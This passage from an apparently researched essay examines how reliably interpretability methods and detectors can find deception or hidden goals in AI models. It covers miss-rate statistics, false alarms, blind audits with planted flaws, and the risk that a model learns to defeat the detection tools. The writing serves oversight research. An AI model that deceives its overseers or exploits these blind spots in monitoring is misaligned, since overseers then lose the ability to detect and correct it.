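With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. A miss rate above 1% would therefore produce no misses in 300 cases less than 5% of the time, so researchers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. With no misses, the limit is roughly 3/n. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a miss, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single miss among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

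The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose instead that the 300 cases are ten scenarios, each reworded 30 times, and that the detector either succeeds on all versions of a scenario or fails on all of them. The test then contains only ten independent cases, and the limit rises to 26%.

The limit also applies only to deception like that in the test. If a tenth of the deception in real use is of a kind the test left out, the detector might miss all of it, and its overall miss rate could be almost 11%. A more capable model may well deceive people in ways its predecessors couldn't.

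### When harmful acts are rare

False alarms can outnumber real detections when harmful acts are rare, and a benchmark can hide this. Suppose that one act in 10,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of harmful acts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million acts, the results would be:

| | Harmful acts | Harmless acts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

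Fewer than one in 100 of the detector's alarms in use is correct, because harmful acts are rare. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless acts, 99% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms in use to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless act in 10,500.

A second detector can reduce false alarms. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and overseers run it on everything the first one flagged. If the two detectors' errors are unrelated, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, few enough for people to investigate. If both wrongly flag crime fiction as criminal planning, the second removes far fewer false alarms. An internal reading can therefore be useful even if it is less accurate than reading the chain of thought, provided it makes different mistakes.

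Researchers can measure a deception detector's false alarms much more easily than its misses, because models produce millions of harmless acts to test it on. A developer could therefore know precisely how often the detector flags harmless acts and still have almost no idea how much deception it misses.

### What a clean result is worth

Investigators can follow up a detector's alarm, but they have nothing to follow up when it finds nothing. This is one reason Neel Nanda is pessimistic in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), although he once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He asks how anyone could show that a model contains no mechanism for deception, and whether they would have to understand 90%, 99%, or 99.99% of the model.

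The value of a clean result depends on how likely the method was to miss the problem. Let p be the chance, before an audit, that a model has a hidden goal, and let m be the chance that the audit would miss it. If the audit never raises false alarms, the chance of a hidden goal after a clean result is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Starting from a 10% chance of a hidden goal, the results are:

| Chance that the audit misses the goal | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit |
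|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.11% |

An auditor who doesn't know the miss rate doesn't know which row applies. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction score can't supply it.

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out any deception hidden in the rest. Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model that they cover. One participant also pointed out that people could miss things in the part they seem to understand, because the exact strengths of an autoencoder's features could carry information that the labels leave out, and many rules that make sense individually could have unexpected effects in combination.

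Some hopes for interpretability depend on understanding a model almost completely. Amodei suggests that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks and establish what dangerous knowledge a model has. Showing that no jailbreaks remain takes much more understanding than finding one. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking, but he still wants to use interpretability alongside other imperfect defences.

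Even a complete list of features might not be enough. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could learn to expect these attacks, but someone searching the program for a "discovered attack" feature would find none, because nothing inside it represents that idea. Smith and colleagues don't think current language models deceive people in quite this way, but they suggest that models that reason at length in vectors might have something in common with the program.

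### Concepts that people don't have

A more capable model might also reason with concepts that people don't have. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports Olah's conjecture about when this would happen. He thought that very simple models are easy to interpret, and that somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity for full concepts and use confused ones instead. He expected concepts to become clearer as models improve further, until the models reach roughly human ability. Beyond that, he expected the concepts to stay clear but become increasingly alien.

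Olah found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older, weaker AlexNet, and this was part of his evidence that networks become easier to interpret as they become more capable. But the two networks also differ in architecture, and Cammarata attributes the messy neurons in older image networks to their architecture. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that greater ability makes networks easier to interpret, and it can't show what happens beyond human level.

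The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth has done much to develop, gives a reason to expect fewer alien concepts. It holds that very different learners tend to arrive at many of the same concepts because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. Any learner that has to predict what happens in a forest, human or not, would benefit from a concept of a tree.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, offers a partial test. It learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could accurately recover many human chess concepts from its network. A superhuman system can therefore share many concepts with people.

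Some of the mismatches may even have come from the human-written rules behind the scores used for comparison. The researchers compared their probes' predictions with scores from Stockfish, a chess program with evaluation rules written by people. A forum post, *Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, points out that some of the largest disagreements came in positions where a queen could be captured. Stockfish's fixed evaluation doesn't account for captures on the next move, which its search handles instead. A test that treated the Stockfish score as correct would count these disagreements as errors by the probe.

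The probes tested only for human concepts, so this study couldn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge was new to people. To find such knowledge, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for directions in the network's activations that separated the moves AlphaZero preferred from worse alternatives. To check that a direction represented something teachable, they tested whether another network could learn it from example positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also looked for concepts that were missing from human play. To test whether concept directions affected the network's play, they strengthened them and observed how its play changed.

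They then turned the remaining concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players solved some puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total, and the smallest gain was equivalent to about one extra puzzle in 16. The paper describes no control group, so the players may have improved partly through practice. In the published version, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) call the study preliminary and a proof of concept.

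The study is still some evidence that people can learn concepts from a system that is better than they are. It can't show what share of the system's concepts people could learn, because the filter kept only those that another network could learn. The discarded candidates may have been mostly noise or may have included real concepts that are hard to teach.

Oversight is also more demanding than the puzzles were. A grandmaster can find the right move without being able to explain the idea behind it, and a strong chess program can confirm that the move is good. An overseer has to judge whether an unfamiliar concept is part of a harmful plan, and may have no way to confirm the answer. Hubinger suggests that AI assistance might help an overseer keep up with models whose concepts a person alone couldn't follow. The overseer would then depend on the assistant's interpretation, so researchers would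 have to test the assistant too.

### A ladder of evidence

Together, these obstacles suggest what researchers would need to show before anyone relied on a method. The requirements below become harder to meet from top to bottom:

| Evidence | What researchers must do | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Advance prediction | State what a model will do in new cases before running them | Achieved for narrow behaviours, such as addition |
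| Intervention | Change a feature and get the predicted change in behaviour | Achieved many times, less reliably over long chains of steps |
| Gain over strong baselines | Do better than the best simpler method | Achieved for some investigations, but seldom for detecting known concepts |
| Blind audits | Find a flaw, or correctly report none, without knowing the answer | Partly achieved, with planted flaws |
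| Known miss rates | Test many varied cases that people have confirmed | Possible for easily labelled concepts, but not yet for strategic deception |
| Stability across model generations | Show that the method keeps working on new models | Not achieved |

How much evidence a method needs depends on its use. If investigators use a feature only to decide where to look, and will check what they find, evidence from advance predictions and interventions may be enough. A monitor that runs beside other monitors should also catch something that the others miss. A developer who wants to release a powerful model because its internals show no sign of a problem needs to know how often the method misses problems, and needs a reason to think that this rate still holds for that model.

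Predictions also have to distinguish an explanation from alternatives. If a model behaves worse after investigators remove its representation of being tested, the removal may only have made it less cautious in general. So investigators should also predict what will stay the same, for example that the model will still refuse dangerous requests it would refuse whether or not it thought it was being tested.

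Blind audits in this field go back to at least 2019, when Hubinger described an "auditing game" that Olah's team at OpenAI used to measure its progress. One researcher alters an image network, for example so that it classifies pictures containing both cats and dogs as rifles. A colleague then tries to work out what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes. The 2025 contest to find a language model's planted objective was a more realistic version, though its auditors could also use other tools.

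Measuring how reliable an audit is requires testing it on many models, including some without a planted flaw, because otherwise an auditor who always reports a flaw would get a perfect score. The flaws should also come from different kinds of training. Even if auditors found the flaw in all of 30 flawed models, the miss rate could still be almost 10%, and that figure would apply only to the kinds of flaws the researchers had thought to plant.

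Stability across model generations may be the hardest requirement. In the discussion of his post, Nanda wrote that he would be "shocked" if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models. He thought this might be possible for a well-studied model in a domain where people can establish the right answers.

Another participant thought that overseers need to know much less, only whether the level of deception is high and rising from one generation to the next, or low and falling. But a trend can mislead people if the detector's miss rate changes too. Suppose one model commits 100 deceptive acts and a detector catches 80% of them, while its successor commits 200 and the detector catches 30%. The number of detected acts falls from 80 to 60 although the true number has doubled.

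To test stability, researchers could fix a method and its threshold on one generation of models and predict its error rates on the next before measuring them. A good record over several generations would be a reason to trust the method on another model of the same kind. That record would be weaker evidence after a large jump in ability or a change in how models reason.

An interpretation could also go out of date if the model keeps learning after release. A participant in the same discussion replied that this would happen only if the extra learning used a sizeable share of the original training compute, and that developers would then have the resources to refit their tools. This reply assumed that nobody was training the model to defeat those tools. More generally, a readout may stop being informative once developers use it as a training target, so its earlier test results may no longer apply.

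Researchers can't yet run these tests on the future systems that matter most, so they have to use substitutes, such as the proxy tasks that Nanda recommends in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. But methods can improve on a proxy task without making progress towards the safety goal behind it. For example, if many teams worked on finding goals that a model learned from documents, their methods could become very good at this but no better at finding goals that a model learned through rewards.

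The teams wouldn't notice this from their scores, which would keep rising. They could check for it by setting aside test models that nobody uses to develop methods, and by having other researchers plant the flaws differently. They could also test the methods on real incidents once investigators have established the causes. If a method improves on the usual task but not on these checks, researchers should change the task.
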